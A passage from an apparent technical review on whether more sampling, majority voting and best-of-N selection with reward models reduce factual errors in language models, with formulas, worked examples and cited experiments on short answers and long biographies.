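independent voters. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied this formula to models acting as judges, which pick the better of two responses. Ten judges, made from five open-weight models with two prompts each, had an average correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Three newer judges from different companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 91% to 93% of the time. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4.

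A high value in this formula does not guarantee an accurate vote. When Hossain and colleagues combined six strong judges with five weaker ones, the group was worth 3.8 independent judges and its vote was right 91.5% of the time, but the three strong judges from different companies reached 93.3% on their own. Voting across models seems worth trying when several are about equally good, but if one is clearly better, using it alone is usually safer.

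### What extra computation cannot add

Voting among one model's samples and reasoning for longer both use more computation without changing the model's knowledge. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, proved a limit on what any such method can achieve.

Their theorem uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. One bit of information halves the number of equally likely possibilities. With A for the right answer, M for the trained model and R for the final output, and for any given question,

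I(A; R) ≤ I(A; M).

Once training ends, the output cannot carry more information about the right answer than the model does, because every sample depends only on the model and the prompts it receives. This limit holds even if the method draws thousands of samples, uses follow-up questions or reads the token probabilities.

Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, turns this limit into a minimum error rate. With m equally likely answers and information measured in bits,

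error rate ≥ 1 − (I(A; M) + 1) / log₂ m.

If a type of question has m = 1,024 equally likely answers, log₂ m is 10. A model with no information about the answer has an error rate of at least 1 − 1/10, or 90%. With 3 bits of information, the minimum falls to 1 − 4/10, or 60%.

The true error rate can be much higher than this minimum, depending on how the model's information is distributed. With an average of 3 bits per fact, the model might fully know 30% of such facts and nothing about the rest, and so be wrong about 70% of the time. Or it might narrow every question down to 128 candidates and be wrong more than 99% of the time. Drawing more samples does not help in either case.

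The numerical bound applies to facts that nobody could work out from general patterns, such as an obscure person's birthday. If one answer is already much likelier than the others, guessing it will do better than the bound suggests. The theorem does not measure how much information a real model has, and extra computation can still help when a model has the information but fails to use it. GPT-5's accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 20.1% with almost no reasoning to 41.4% with an average of 477 reasoning tokens. A model with a search engine can exceed the bound because the search supplies information from outside the model.

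### Fourteen models on factual questions

Zhao and colleagues then tested how much models benefit in practice from reasoning longer. They gave 14 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, three sets of factual questions and no access to search. They told most models to answer only when sure, and varied how long each one reasoned.

Only the two Gemini 2.5 models became consistently more accurate with longer reasoning, mainly because the smallest token limits had cut their reasoning short. o4-mini's accuracy hardly changed when it used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens. Several models gave more wrong answers with longer reasoning. On SimpleQA, the share of questions answered wrongly rose by over 15 percentage points for GPT-5 mini and by 25 for gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. Of gpt-oss-20b's new wrong answers, 95% were to questions it had declined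 to answer after shorter reasoning.

In one example, gpt-oss-20b was asked what year AAAI, an association of AI researchers, honoured a particular person. With little reasoning, it considered a few possibilities and abstained. When it reasoned for longer, it guessed 2005 and then wrote about checking a CV and a website it could not open. Later in the same sample, without any new evidence, it said it was "fairly sure" and answered 2005, which was wrong.

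Zhao and colleagues also tested majority voting, using five of the models and up to 15 samples per question. Voting rarely made the models more accurate. o3-mini did not improve. On SimpleQA, GPT-5 mini gained about one point and Gemini 2.5 Flash gained four, the most of the five. But all five gave fewer wrong answers. The share of wrong answers fell by about 5 points for o3-mini, 8 for GPT-5 mini and more than 15 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B.

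Most of that reduction came from abstention. Among the questions where a single sample was wrong but the 15-sample vote was not, the table shows the share where the vote produced no answer rather than the right one.

| Model | SimpleQA | FACTS Parametric |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 73.9% | 85.5% |
| o3-mini | 79.6% | 86.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.1% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.7% | 99.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 92.6% | 98.6% |

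Voting can remove a false answer even when the model never had the right one, probably because "I don't know" counts as an answer in the vote. If five of 15 samples say "I don't know" and the other ten each give a different name, "I don't know" wins. This helps users, but only with errors that vary between samples. If the other ten samples all give the same wrong name, voting selects that name.

Extra computation improved accuracy much more when the model could search for information. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a test that requires finding obscure and scattered information. With a search tool, more computation raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, accuracy stayed the same even though the model used nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens, and wrong answers rose by more than ten percentage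 points.

All of these tests used short answers, and Zhao and colleagues did not examine open-ended writing. The theorem is not limited to short answers, so it applies to each claim in a biography as much as to an answer that is a single name. The benefit of abstention is harder to get in long responses, because picking one biography out of twenty cannot replace a wrong name in it with "I don't know".

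## How best-of-N selection works and what limits it

Only four of the twenty biographies of Afonso II named the right mother, so a vote on her name returned the wrong answer. A program that compared each name with a royal genealogy would have found the right one, Dulce, even if only one biography had mentioned her. Best-of-N relies on a scorer of this kind, though usually a less reliable one, and returns the highest-scoring response unchanged.

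Best-of-N can succeed when only one sample contains the right answer, provided that the scorer gives that sample the highest score, whereas voting requires the right answer to be common among the samples. Best-of-N also works on text with no short answer to count, such as a biography, because the scorer evaluates the full response.

### Kinds of scorer

A few scorers are exact. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a formal proof only if every step is valid. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) point out in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that missing a right answer does little harm with such a checker, because the software can keep sampling until one passes. Unit tests, which run a program on example inputs, are less reliable because a wrong program can pass all of them.

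Most questions have no exact checker, so developers often use a reward model, which learns from pairs of responses in which people or another model marked one as better. With r₁ and r₂ for the rewards of two responses, the usual formula, as Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) give it in *RewardBench 2*, is

P(first response preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

A response whose reward is one point higher thus has a 73% chance of being preferred. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. The formula does not include truth, so a reward model learns to score accurate responses higher only to the extent that the people or models that made the choices detected errors and marked responses down for them.

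A general language model can also act as the scorer, and it seems to do this better when it compares the candidates side by side. On *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o scored 60.9% when it chose among long responses and 41.1% when it graded each one separately. Much of the difference came from ties, which the test counts as failures.

The easiest scorer to obtain is the model that wrote the samples. But self-rating adds no outside information, so the limit that Zhao, Hooi and Ng proved for repeated sampling also applies to it. For example, a model that usually names Urraca as Afonso's mother will probably also rate that answer highly.

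### Coverage and selection

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, separate two things that best-of-N needs. The samples must include a right answer, and the scorer must pick it out. The chance that at least one sample is right is the coverage. If each sample is right with probability p, all N are wrong with probability (1 − p)^N, so

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each sample independently has a p = 0.3 chance of being correct, the chance that all N = 8 samples are wrong is 0.7^8, or about 6%, so coverage (the chance that at least one is correct) is about 94%.

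Coverage grows more slowly when questions differ in difficulty, as real ones do. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), Llama-3-8B-Instruct is right in 27% of its samples on 128 competition problems. The formula would give 96% coverage with ten samples, but actual coverage is 61% because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

Now suppose that a checker passes 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. The software picks one of the passing answers at random, or returns nothing if none passes. If 30% of samples are right, each sample has three possible outcomes:

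- It is right and passes, with probability 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27.
- It is wrong and passes, with probability 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07.
- It fails, with probability 0.66.

Among passing answers, the share that are right is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or about 79%. Drawing more samples makes it likelier that something passes, but it does not change this share. With a for the probability that a sample is right and passes, and s for the probability that it passes at all, Iyengar's formula for the result is

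accuracy = (a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The second factor is the chance that at least one sample passes. It approaches 1 as N grows, so accuracy approaches a / s.

| Samples | Coverage | Returns a right answer | Returns a wrong answer | Returns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 27% | 7% | 66% |
| 2 | 51% | 45% | 12% | 44% |
| 4 | 76% | 64% | 17% | 19% |
| 8 | 94% | 77% | 20% | 4% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 79% | 21% | 0.1% |

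Going from one sample to 16 nearly triples the right answers, but it also triples the wrong ones, because both replace abstentions. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Stroebl and colleagues applied a penalty for each wrong program that passed a set of unit tests. Even when they treated computation as free, the best number of samples was often below ten. With a high enough penalty, it was better not to use a weak model at all.

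The ceiling is much lower on hard questions. If only 2% of samples are right, the ceiling with the same checker is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.098), or about 16%. A stricter checker helps more than extra samples do. If the checker passed 1% of wrong answers instead of 10%, the ceiling in the first example would rise from 79% to 97%.

A checker that works well for one model may be too lenient for a better one. On a set of short programming tasks, Iyengar found that the standard tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, but 31% of those written by GPT-4o, which made fewer mistakes.

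Several imperfect judges can be better than one, but only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar compared one call to a randomly chosen language-model judge with a majority vote of nine such calls, using a pool of eight judges. On MATH-500, the single call accepted 51% of wrong answers and the majority accepted 53%, because a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Accuracy on MATH-500 hardly changed. On GPQA's science questions, the majority accepted fewer wrong answers, and accuracy with 64 samples rose by 4.8 points.

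### Why a larger N can make the result worse

In the checker example, accuracy levels off as N grows. When the software always picks the highest-scoring response, accuracy can fall. Suppose that one response in 1,000 is a polished falsehood that the scorer rates above every true response. The software picks such a response whenever the samples include one, which happens 0.8% of the time with eight samples, 9.5% with 100 and 63% with 1,000. As N grows, the highest-scoring response is increasingly likely to be one that the scorer overrates, which is called over-optimisation.

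Iyengar shows that as N grows, accuracy under top-score selection approaches the share of correct answers among the very highest-scoring responses, regardless of how the scorer ranks the rest. A scorer can therefore rank most responses well and still be a poor choice for a large N.

Researchers often describe how far best-of-N moves from the original model with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions. Here, one is the distribution of single samples and the other is the distribution of responses that best-of-N returns. To calculate it, rank all possible responses by score on a scale from 0 to 1, so that a single sample is equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale. The highest of N samples then has the density N × v^(N−1) at rank v, and the divergence is

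∫ N v^(N−1) log(N v^(N−1)) dv = log N − (N − 1)/N, with the integral running from 0 to 1.

This comes to 1.2 for N = 8, 3.2 for N = 64 and 8.2 for N = 10,000. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is an upper bound for language models, whose possible responses form a discrete set. The actual divergence can be far lower. For example, if a model has only two possible responses, each equally likely, the divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69, for any N.

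Because the bound grows slowly with N, best-of-N changes the model's behaviour fairly little. But the bound depends only on N, so it is the same whether the scorer favours true responses or false ones.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bring in the scorer's errors. They compare the true quality of the response that best-of-N returns with the quality that some better policy would achieve. Up to constant factors, and once N is large enough, the shortfall is at most

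R × C × log(R/ε) / N + √(N × ε²).

R is the highest possible reward, and ε² is the scorer's mean squared error on the model's ordinary responses. C measures how rarely the model produces the kind of response the better policy would give. If that policy always answers correctly and the model does so with probability p, C is 1/p.

The first term shrinks as N grows, because a good response becomes likelier to appear. The second term grows, because the scorer has more chances to make a serious mistake. In the example of the polished falsehood, if a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and the scorer is accurate on everything else, its mean squared error is only about 0.001. But with 1,000 samples the second term is √(1,000 × 0.001) = 1, which is as large as the difference between a right answer and a wrong one.

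Huang, Block and colleagues also construct cases in which the shortfall grows roughly as √(N × ε²), because an upper bound alone would not prove that best-of-N gets worse. These are worst cases, and a real scorer may do much better.

They also propose a more cautious method. It computes a threshold from the scores, discards responses below it, and picks randomly among the rest, favoring those with higher scores. Its guarantee does not weaken as N grows. With OASST, a small reward model, best-of-N lowered Phi-3-Mini's accuracy on GSM8K by 5.6%, while the cautious method raised it by 0.9%, a change too small to distinguish from zero. With the strongest reward model on that test, the two methods did about equally well.

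### How much best-of-N improves answers

The choice of scorer had a larger effect in the same experiments. The table shows the percentage change in Phi-3-Mini's accuracy when best-of-N chose from 8,192 samples, compared with a single sample. The MMLU questions covered mathematics and chemistry.

| Reward model | Parameters | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | −5.6% | +3.3% |
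| GEMMA-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +7.6% | +15.4% |
| LLAMA-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +25.4% | +41.7% |
| ARMO-RM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +16.2% | +21.7% |

The margins of error are about one point on GSM8K and four to six points on the other two tests, so chance could explain OASST's loss on MMLU but not its loss on GSM8K.

In 2024, Brown and colleagues found a wide gap between how often a model produces a correct answer and how often selection methods pick one. They drew 10,000 samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct for each of 128 MATH problems. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. They tried selecting answers by majority vote, best-of-N with a reward model, and a vote weighted by reward. Over the same range, the best result among these methods rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

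On the easier GSM8K benchmark, Brown and colleagues read 105 samples with correct answers and judged the reasoning valid in over 90% of them. This suggests that lucky guesses don't explain most of the coverage there, and that a good scorer would usually have had valid reasoning to recognise.

On programming tasks, a system can select answers by running tests. With 250 samples per problem, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 56% of a set of real software issues, up from 15.9% with one. But Brown and colleagues selected answers with the benchmark's own grading tests, so the 56% is coverage, the share of issues that at least one sample solved. A programmer fixing a new bug would not usually have those tests.

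More recent scorers do much better on mathematics. Iyengar reports that Weaver, which combines the scores of many weaker scorers, reached 86% on MATH-500 when choosing among four samples from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and 93% when choosing among 64. Selection by language-model judges reached about 81%. The 2024 result used a smaller model and other problems, so it is not directly comparable. On GPQA, Weaver reached only about 43%, less than the 46% to 49% from a single call to one judge. Developers therefore have to test a scorer on the kind of question they will use it for.

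A good general reward model may not be the best choice for factual questions. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose among the same 16 samples per prompt, on tests that included mathematics, programming and general knowledge. A reward model's average score on their benchmark had a correlation of 0.87 with its average best-of-16 result, but the correlation was lower on PopQA, the test of factual recall.

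### Whether reward models prefer true responses

Reward models can recognise many falsehoods. The factuality part of RewardBench 2 gives them four responses to a real user's question, only one of which is accurate. The models at the top of the overall ranking chose the accurate response between 67% and 87% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Malik and colleagues produced some of the inaccurate responses by instructing a model to make subtle errors, and two language models decided which responses were accurate. The scores may therefore differ for errors that models make on their own, especially errors that the two judges would also make.

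Other experiments change only how a response is presented. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), researchers attached high and low confidence ratings to copies of the same response. Reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, whether the response was good or bad.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found the same tendency in five reward models, four of them recent, by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. All five models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged. When the right answer was the hedged one, their accuracy in choosing it fell by 22.6% on average.

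This matters for hallucination because hedging or abstaining is often the best response available. Voting can return "I don't know" if enough samples give that answer. Best-of-N with one of these reward models would probably choose a confident guess over a cautious sample, though neither experiment tested complete refusals.

The evidence on length is less uniform. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models and language-model judges favoured the more structured response 89.5% of the time and the longer one 60.1% of the time. Fein and colleagues paired wrong solutions to maths problems with short and long versions of right ones. The oldest reward model usually chose the right solution when it was long, but did no better than chance when it was short. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a short wrong solution to a long right one. Their developers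 had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

Length bias may lower accuracy only slightly on problems with a definite answer. When Fein and colleagues reduced it by removing the part of each reward model's internal activations that tracked length, average best-of-64 accuracy on GSM8K rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%. They note that the effect is harder to measure in open-ended writing.

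Reward models' tendency to agree with the user is a more serious problem for factual accuracy. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model could judge correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favoured the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing a single direction from the models' activations did not fix this without also making them less likely to agree with users who were right.

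Correcting biases one at a time may not be enough. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that current reward models have several biases at once, including a preference for hallucinated supporting details. It argues that reducing one bias can shift optimisation pressure to another.

Even a score based on checked claims can favour the wrong response. One of the training methods that Amatya and colleagues reproduced uses S/(1 + T) as the main term of its reward, where S is the number of true claims and T is the total. A reply with two claims, both true, gets 2/3, or 0.67. The biography of Afonso, with 15 true claims and five false ones, gets 15/21, or 0.71, so it ranks higher. Some preference for detail is reasonable, since a two-claim biography is of little use. But irrelevant true claims also raise this term, and 36% of the biographies from the model trained this way contained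 some.

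## Why the best of several long responses still contains errors

Real scorers overrate some responses, which limits best-of-N. But even if a scorer counted every false claim correctly, the best of several long responses would still contain errors, because usually all of them do.

If a response has m claims, each independently true with probability p, then all of them are true with probability p^m. With p = 0.8, a response with one claim is free of errors 80% of the time. With ten claims, that falls to 11%, and with 50 claims, to about one response in 70,000.

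If a response makes m claims, each independently true with probability p, it contains m(1 − p) false claims on average, with a standard deviation of √(m × p × (1 − p)). With 50 claims and p = 0.8, the average is 10 and the standard deviation is 2.8, so nearly four in five samples have between 7 and 13 false claims.

Fifty claims is realistic for a long response. Zhao and colleagues tested the effects of early errors in GPT-4o biographies that had about 60 facts after the first sentence. A precision of 0.8 is low for the best current models, and this section covers higher precision below.

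### Why exact voting has nothing to count

Self-consistency works only when some samples match. In the simplified model, two samples match only if they are right and wrong about the same claims. Even if each false claim could take only one form, two samples would agree on a given claim with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and on all 50 with probability 0.68^50, or about one in 240 million. Sixteen samples would almost certainly be sixteen different texts with one vote each, and breaking the tie at random would be no better on average than generating a single sample.

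Real texts match even less often because they also differ in wording, order and choice of facts. In an open-ended example from *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (2023), the answer is a list of entities, and no two sampled lists are the same. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that ten responses of about 500 words each typically contained over 600 distinct claims in total.

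Some of these differences are only in expression. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (2025) notes that summaries and explanations with the same meaning often differ in wording and structure. Exact matching counts them as disagreements, a flaw that *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) also points out.

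Comparing whole texts by meaning solves the problem of different wording, but the vote still can't settle individual claims. Suppose two biographies of Afonso II agree on everything except his birth year. If the software treats them as the same response, the vote cannot separate the right year from the wrong one. If it treats them as different, nearly every biography will count as a separate response and get only one vote. Voting on the birth year alone would work, but that means counting claims instead of responses.

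### The best of 16 with a perfect scorer

Best-of-N doesn't need matching samples. With a perfect scorer, it returns the sample with the fewest false claims, and on average that sample has about

m(1 − p) − c × √(m × p × (1 − p))

of them. Here c is the average distance of the best of N draws from the mean of a normal distribution (the bell curve), in standard deviations. For 16 samples, c is 1.77.

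With 50 claims this gives 10 − 1.77 × 2.83, or about 5 false claims, half as many as in an ordinary sample. With 200 claims it gives 40 − 1.77 × 5.66, or about 30, so three-quarters of the errors remain. A response four times as long has four times as many false claims on average, but the standard deviation only doubles. Longer samples therefore differ less in overall accuracy, so the scorer's choice removes a smaller share of the errors.

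The normal curve is a poor fit when errors are few, so the table uses exact probabilities, still with p = 0.8.

| Claims | False claims in one sample | In the best of 16 | Share of errors removed | Chance that any of the 16 is free of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | almost 0 | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 10 | 2 | 0.2 | 92% | 84% |
| 20 | 4 | 1.2 | 71% | 17% |
| 50 | 10 | 5.3 | 47% | 0.02% |
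| 200 | 40 | 30 | 24% | practically 0 |

In the first row, the response is a single final answer, and best-of-N with a perfect scorer almost always succeeds. The benefit shrinks steadily as the number of claims grows.

Drawing more samples reduces errors slowly. For the response with 200 claims, going from 16 samples to 64 lowers the number of false claims from 30 to about 27. Halving the original 40 false claims would take roughly 6,000 samples.

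Choosing among smaller pieces works much better. Suppose the software divides the 200 claims into 20 passages of ten and picks the best of 16 versions of each passage. The second row of the table then applies to each passage, and about three false claims remain in total instead of 30. This assumes that the chosen passages fit together without contradictions, which is more likely for a list of facts than for an argument.

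Whether any sample is free of errors depends mostly on the expected number of errors per response, so more accurate models can write longer responses before selection stops working. If errors were independent at the 3.7% rate that gpt-5-thinking had on biographies, a response with 50 claims would have no errors 15% of the time, and at least one of 16 such responses would have none 93% of the time. With 200 claims per response, the chance that at least one of 16 has no errors falls below 1%.

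In practice, precision also falls as a response gets longer. Zhao and colleagues tested whether this happens because models run out of facts they can state reliably. They compared GPT-4o's 400-word responses about either a person's early life or the person's career with responses that gave 200 words to each topic. Precision was 86.0% when each response stayed on one topic and 88.3% when it covered both. Placing as many as about 400 words on another topic before a passage about a career hardly changed that passage's precision, so length alone was not the cause. Asking for a longer text on one subject therefore adds claims that are less reliable than the earlier ones, and the last row of the table is probably too optimistic.

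### An imperfect scorer

Suppose the scorer's ratings have a correlation of only 0.3 with the number of true claims, where 1 would be perfect and 0 useless. If both follow a normal distribution, the top-rated of 16 responses is 1.77 standard deviations above average in its rating, but only 0.3 × 1.77 = 0.53 above average in its accuracy. The reduction in false claims shrinks by the same factor:

- With 50 claims, 8.5 false claims remain out of 10.
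- With 200 claims, 37 remain out of 40.

A scorer this weak needs about 21 samples to do as well as a perfect scorer choosing between two. The calculation also assumes that the scorer is as reliable among its highest-rated responses as it is among the others, and over-optimisation can make the real result worse.

### Errors that every sample shares

In the simplified model, every claim has the same chance of being false. In real responses, some claims are nearly always right, and others are stable errors, such as naming Afonso's wife as his mother. Unequal chances reduce the variation between samples, because a claim that is always false adds an error to every sample and doesn't help the scorer choose between them.

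Suppose that three of the ten false claims recur in every sample. The other 47 claims then have seven errors on average, with a standard deviation of 2.4. A perfect scorer choosing among 16 samples reduces those seven to about 2.7. Adding the three recurring errors gives 5.7, compared with 5.0 by the same formula when no errors recur in every sample. Drawing more samples cannot bring the total below three.

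| Treatment | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| One sample | 40 | 10 |
| Best of 16, perfect scorer | 44.3 | 5.7 |
| Replace false claims with true versions from other samples | 47 | 3 |
| Delete every false claim | 40 | 0 |
| Replace where possible, delete the rest | 47 | 0 |

At least in this model, the samples alone are enough to correct the claims that vary between them. Each of the 47 varying claims is false about 15% of the time, so a vote among 16 samples would nearly always pick the true version. The vote would not remove the three stable errors, which require outside evidence, such as a search. Deleting false claims shortens the text, which lowers recall compared with replacing them with true ones.

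### Errors that come together

The independence assumption matters more than any other in the statistical model. Suppose the language model sometimes confuses Afonso II with another king of the same name. Half of its samples describe the right king and have a precision of 0.9, while the other half mix the two up and have a precision of 0.7. The average precision is still 0.8, but a scorer can now choose between good and bad samples. With 50 claims per response, the average response contains 10 false claims and the best of 16 contains about 2.3. With 200 claims, the average is 40 and the best of 16 contains about 14.

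In general, if r is the average correlation between errors in two claims from the same sample, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is

m × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (m − 1) × r).

In the example, the correlation r is only 0.0625, but because it links every pair of claims, it multiplies the variance by 4 with 50 claims and by 13 with 200. With independent errors, the share of errors that best-of-N removes shrinks towards zero as responses get longer. In the example, that share never falls below about half, because a sample about the right king has half the average error rate at any length.

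The formula also explains why it matters little how finely a checker splits the text. Bhardwaj and colleagues scored the same biographies with two checkers, and Segment-Score found about 28 segments per response while FActScore found about 100 facts. Several small facts taken from one false statement are likely to be false together, so treating all 100 as independent would understate how much selection can help.

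Best-of-N benefits only from variation among samples for the same prompt, since it cannot replace a biography of an obscure king with one of a famous king. Suppose half of all prompts are easy, with a precision of 0.95, half are hard, with a precision of 0.65, and errors within each prompt are independent. With 50 claims per response, the best of 16 then contains about 0.3 false claims on the easy prompts and 12 on the hard ones. The average is about 6, slightly more than if all the prompts were equally difficult. Measuring r across all the responses together would mix in the differences between prompts and give 0.14, and the formula would then wrongly give zero errors for the best of 16.

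### Whether one false claim leads to others

Errors might also occur together because a model builds on its own mistakes. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 questions that the models often answered wrongly and then explained with at least one false claim. When shown these claims separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of them as wrong and GPT-4 recognised 87%. The models probably would not have made some of these claims without a wrong answer to justify.

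The effect seems much weaker in biographies. Zhao and colleagues made the first sentence of GPT-4o's biographies false, for example by changing a birth date, and had the model continue. The precision of the remaining text was 91.2% after the false sentence and 90.8% after the original. Few other facts in a biography depend on the birth date, but a model that starts with a wrong answer then has to justify it in the explanation. Selection may therefore work better on explanations than on collections of separate facts.

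They also measured how errors cluster in unaltered biographies. Errors had a correlation of about 0.1 between neighbouring facts and close to zero between facts further apart. A correlation only between neighbours raises the variance in the number of errors by about a fifth at any response length, so the best of 16 would leave 4.5 false claims instead of 5. But this measurement compares each fact with its own response's average, so it would not detect a sample in which every claim was more likely to be false, as in the mix-up of the two kings.

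Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found stronger clustering of false claims in Qwen3-8B. Across all responses, a claim was false 65% of the time after a false claim and 23% of the time after a true one. Among responses with both true and false claims, the figures were 50% and 29%. The difference between the two percentages roughly equals the correlation between neighbouring claims, so the correlation is about 0.42 across all responses and 0.21 among the mixed ones. Some prompts are harder than others, which probably accounts for much of the larger correlation and may still inflate the smaller one.

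Chakrabarti argues that false claims make later ones more likely, and that this effect grows with model size. In responses with both true and false claims, a false claim made the next one 1.08 times as likely to be false for the smallest Qwen3 model and 1.71 times as likely for the 8-billion-parameter model. Even if a correlation of 0.21 between neighbouring claims came entirely from variation within prompts, and faded with distance in the usual way, the best of 16 responses would still contain nearly four of the ten false claims.

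### Measured variation between samples

A direct test needs several responses to each prompt, all scored claim by claim. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) provide one in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, a study of privacy-preserving training. They fine-tuned versions of GPT-J, an open model from 2021, to write encyclopedia articles. On 250 topics, articles from the version without privacy protection had an average precision of 30.4%. The best article on each topic averaged 42.5% and the worst 18.8%. There were about four articles per topic, judging by the number scored.

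Choosing the best of four with full knowledge of the scores would therefore have raised precision by 12 points, but more than half of the claims in the chosen articles would still have been unsupported. The true gain is probably smaller, because an automatic checker produced the scores and some articles scored highest due to mistakes in their favour.

These figures also allow a rough test of whether errors in different claims are independent. The average gap of 23.7 points between the best and worst samples corresponds to a standard deviation of about 11.5 points. The same model's articles on other topics had about ten claims each, and ten independent claims with a precision of 30.4% would give a standard deviation of 14.5 points. The samples thus varied slightly less than the simplified model predicts, and there is no sign of a large difference between good and bad samples. However, topics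 of unequal difficulty and claims that rarely change between samples would both reduce the variation, so the result could hide a modest correlation between errors.

Many false claims did recur. In articles on artificial intelligence and science, 23% to 25% of this model's distinct false claims appeared in at least two articles on the same topic. Because each appeared at least twice, they made up nearly 40% or more of all false statements. Appearing in two articles is a looser standard than the one for stable errors, and the low temperature of 0.3 would also have made the samples more alike.

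GPT-J is old and its articles were only about 90 words long, so the amount of variation and the share of recurring errors may differ in current models. Bhardwaj and colleagues have released a better source of evidence, with about 65,000 scored responses from three newer models and usually ten to twenty responses per topic. They try to predict the average precision for each topic, but the same data could show how much better the best sample is than a typical one.

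## Experiments on long responses: choosing a response or choosing its claims

A few experiments have used the same prompts to compare choosing one of several long responses with combining claims from all of them. Most date from 2024 and used models that are now far out of date, so the differences between methods matter more than the scores.

### Asking the model to pick a response

Universal self-consistency (USC) asks the model to choose a response instead of counting votes. The software draws several samples, puts them all in one prompt, asks the model which is most consistent with the others, and returns that sample unchanged. USC doesn't require software to extract or match answers, so it works on any kind of text.

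*Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, the original 2023 study of USC, used eight samples per question from Google's PaLM 2-L and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. On maths problems, USC did about as well as majority voting. PaLM 2-L scored 85.7% on GSM8K at temperature 0, 90.4% with majority voting and 90.2% with USC.

USC also helped on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions. The answers are free text, usually about a sentence long. The share of answers that an automatic judge rated truthful rose from 62.1% to 67.7% for PaLM 2-L and from 79.8% to 82.5% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

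The study's longest outputs were summaries, scored by their similarity to a reference summary. On government reports, USC raised the main word-overlap score from 38.8 to 40.2. Asking the model to choose the most detailed summary instead of the most consistent one raised it to 42.4. These scores don't measure how many claims are false, so the study doesn't show whether USC makes long responses more accurate.

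Shuffling the samples in the prompt made little difference. Adding more samples did not always help, and accuracy on GSM8K fell when the model chose among 16, possibly because models are poor at counting and at comparing many texts in one prompt.

### Scoring each claim against the other samples

Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Grained Self-Endorsement Improves Factuality and Reasoning*, applied the idea of agreement to single claims. Their method starts like this:

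1. Draw ten responses to the prompt.
2. Have the model split each response into claims.
3. For each claim, show the model one of the other nine responses, tell it to treat that response as true, and ask whether the claim is then true, false or inconclusive. Repeat for the other eight.
4. Give the claim an endorsement score, which is roughly the share of the other responses that support it.

With N responses, the score of claim f is

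E(f) = (1/(N − 1)) × Σ 1[response k supports f], with the sum running over the other responses.

In the earlier example of twenty biographies of Afonso II, sixteen named the wrong mother and nine gave the right birth year. For a biography with the wrong mother, 15 of the other 19 agree, so that claim scores 15/19, or 0.79. The right birth year scores only 8/19, or 0.42. Endorsement measures agreement, so an error repeated in most samples gets a high score.

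The scores can then be used to select a response or to rewrite one. In selection, the software averages the scores of the claims in each response and returns the response with the highest average. In rewriting, it keeps only well-endorsed claims from all ten responses, groups similar ones, takes one from each group, and has the model answer the question again with this list as source material. The threshold for keeping a claim was support from all nine other responses for the smaller of the two models tested, and from eight for the larger.

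Wang, Song and colleagues tested both versions on the 183 people from the original FActScore study, using that study's automatic checker. The numbers of false claims below are approximate, calculated by multiplying the average number of claims by the error rate.

| Method | LLaMA2-7B precision | False claims | LLaMA2-70B precision | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 53.2% | 7.9 | 63.1% | 7.4 |
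| USC | 53.5% | 7.4 | 61.6% | 7.8 |
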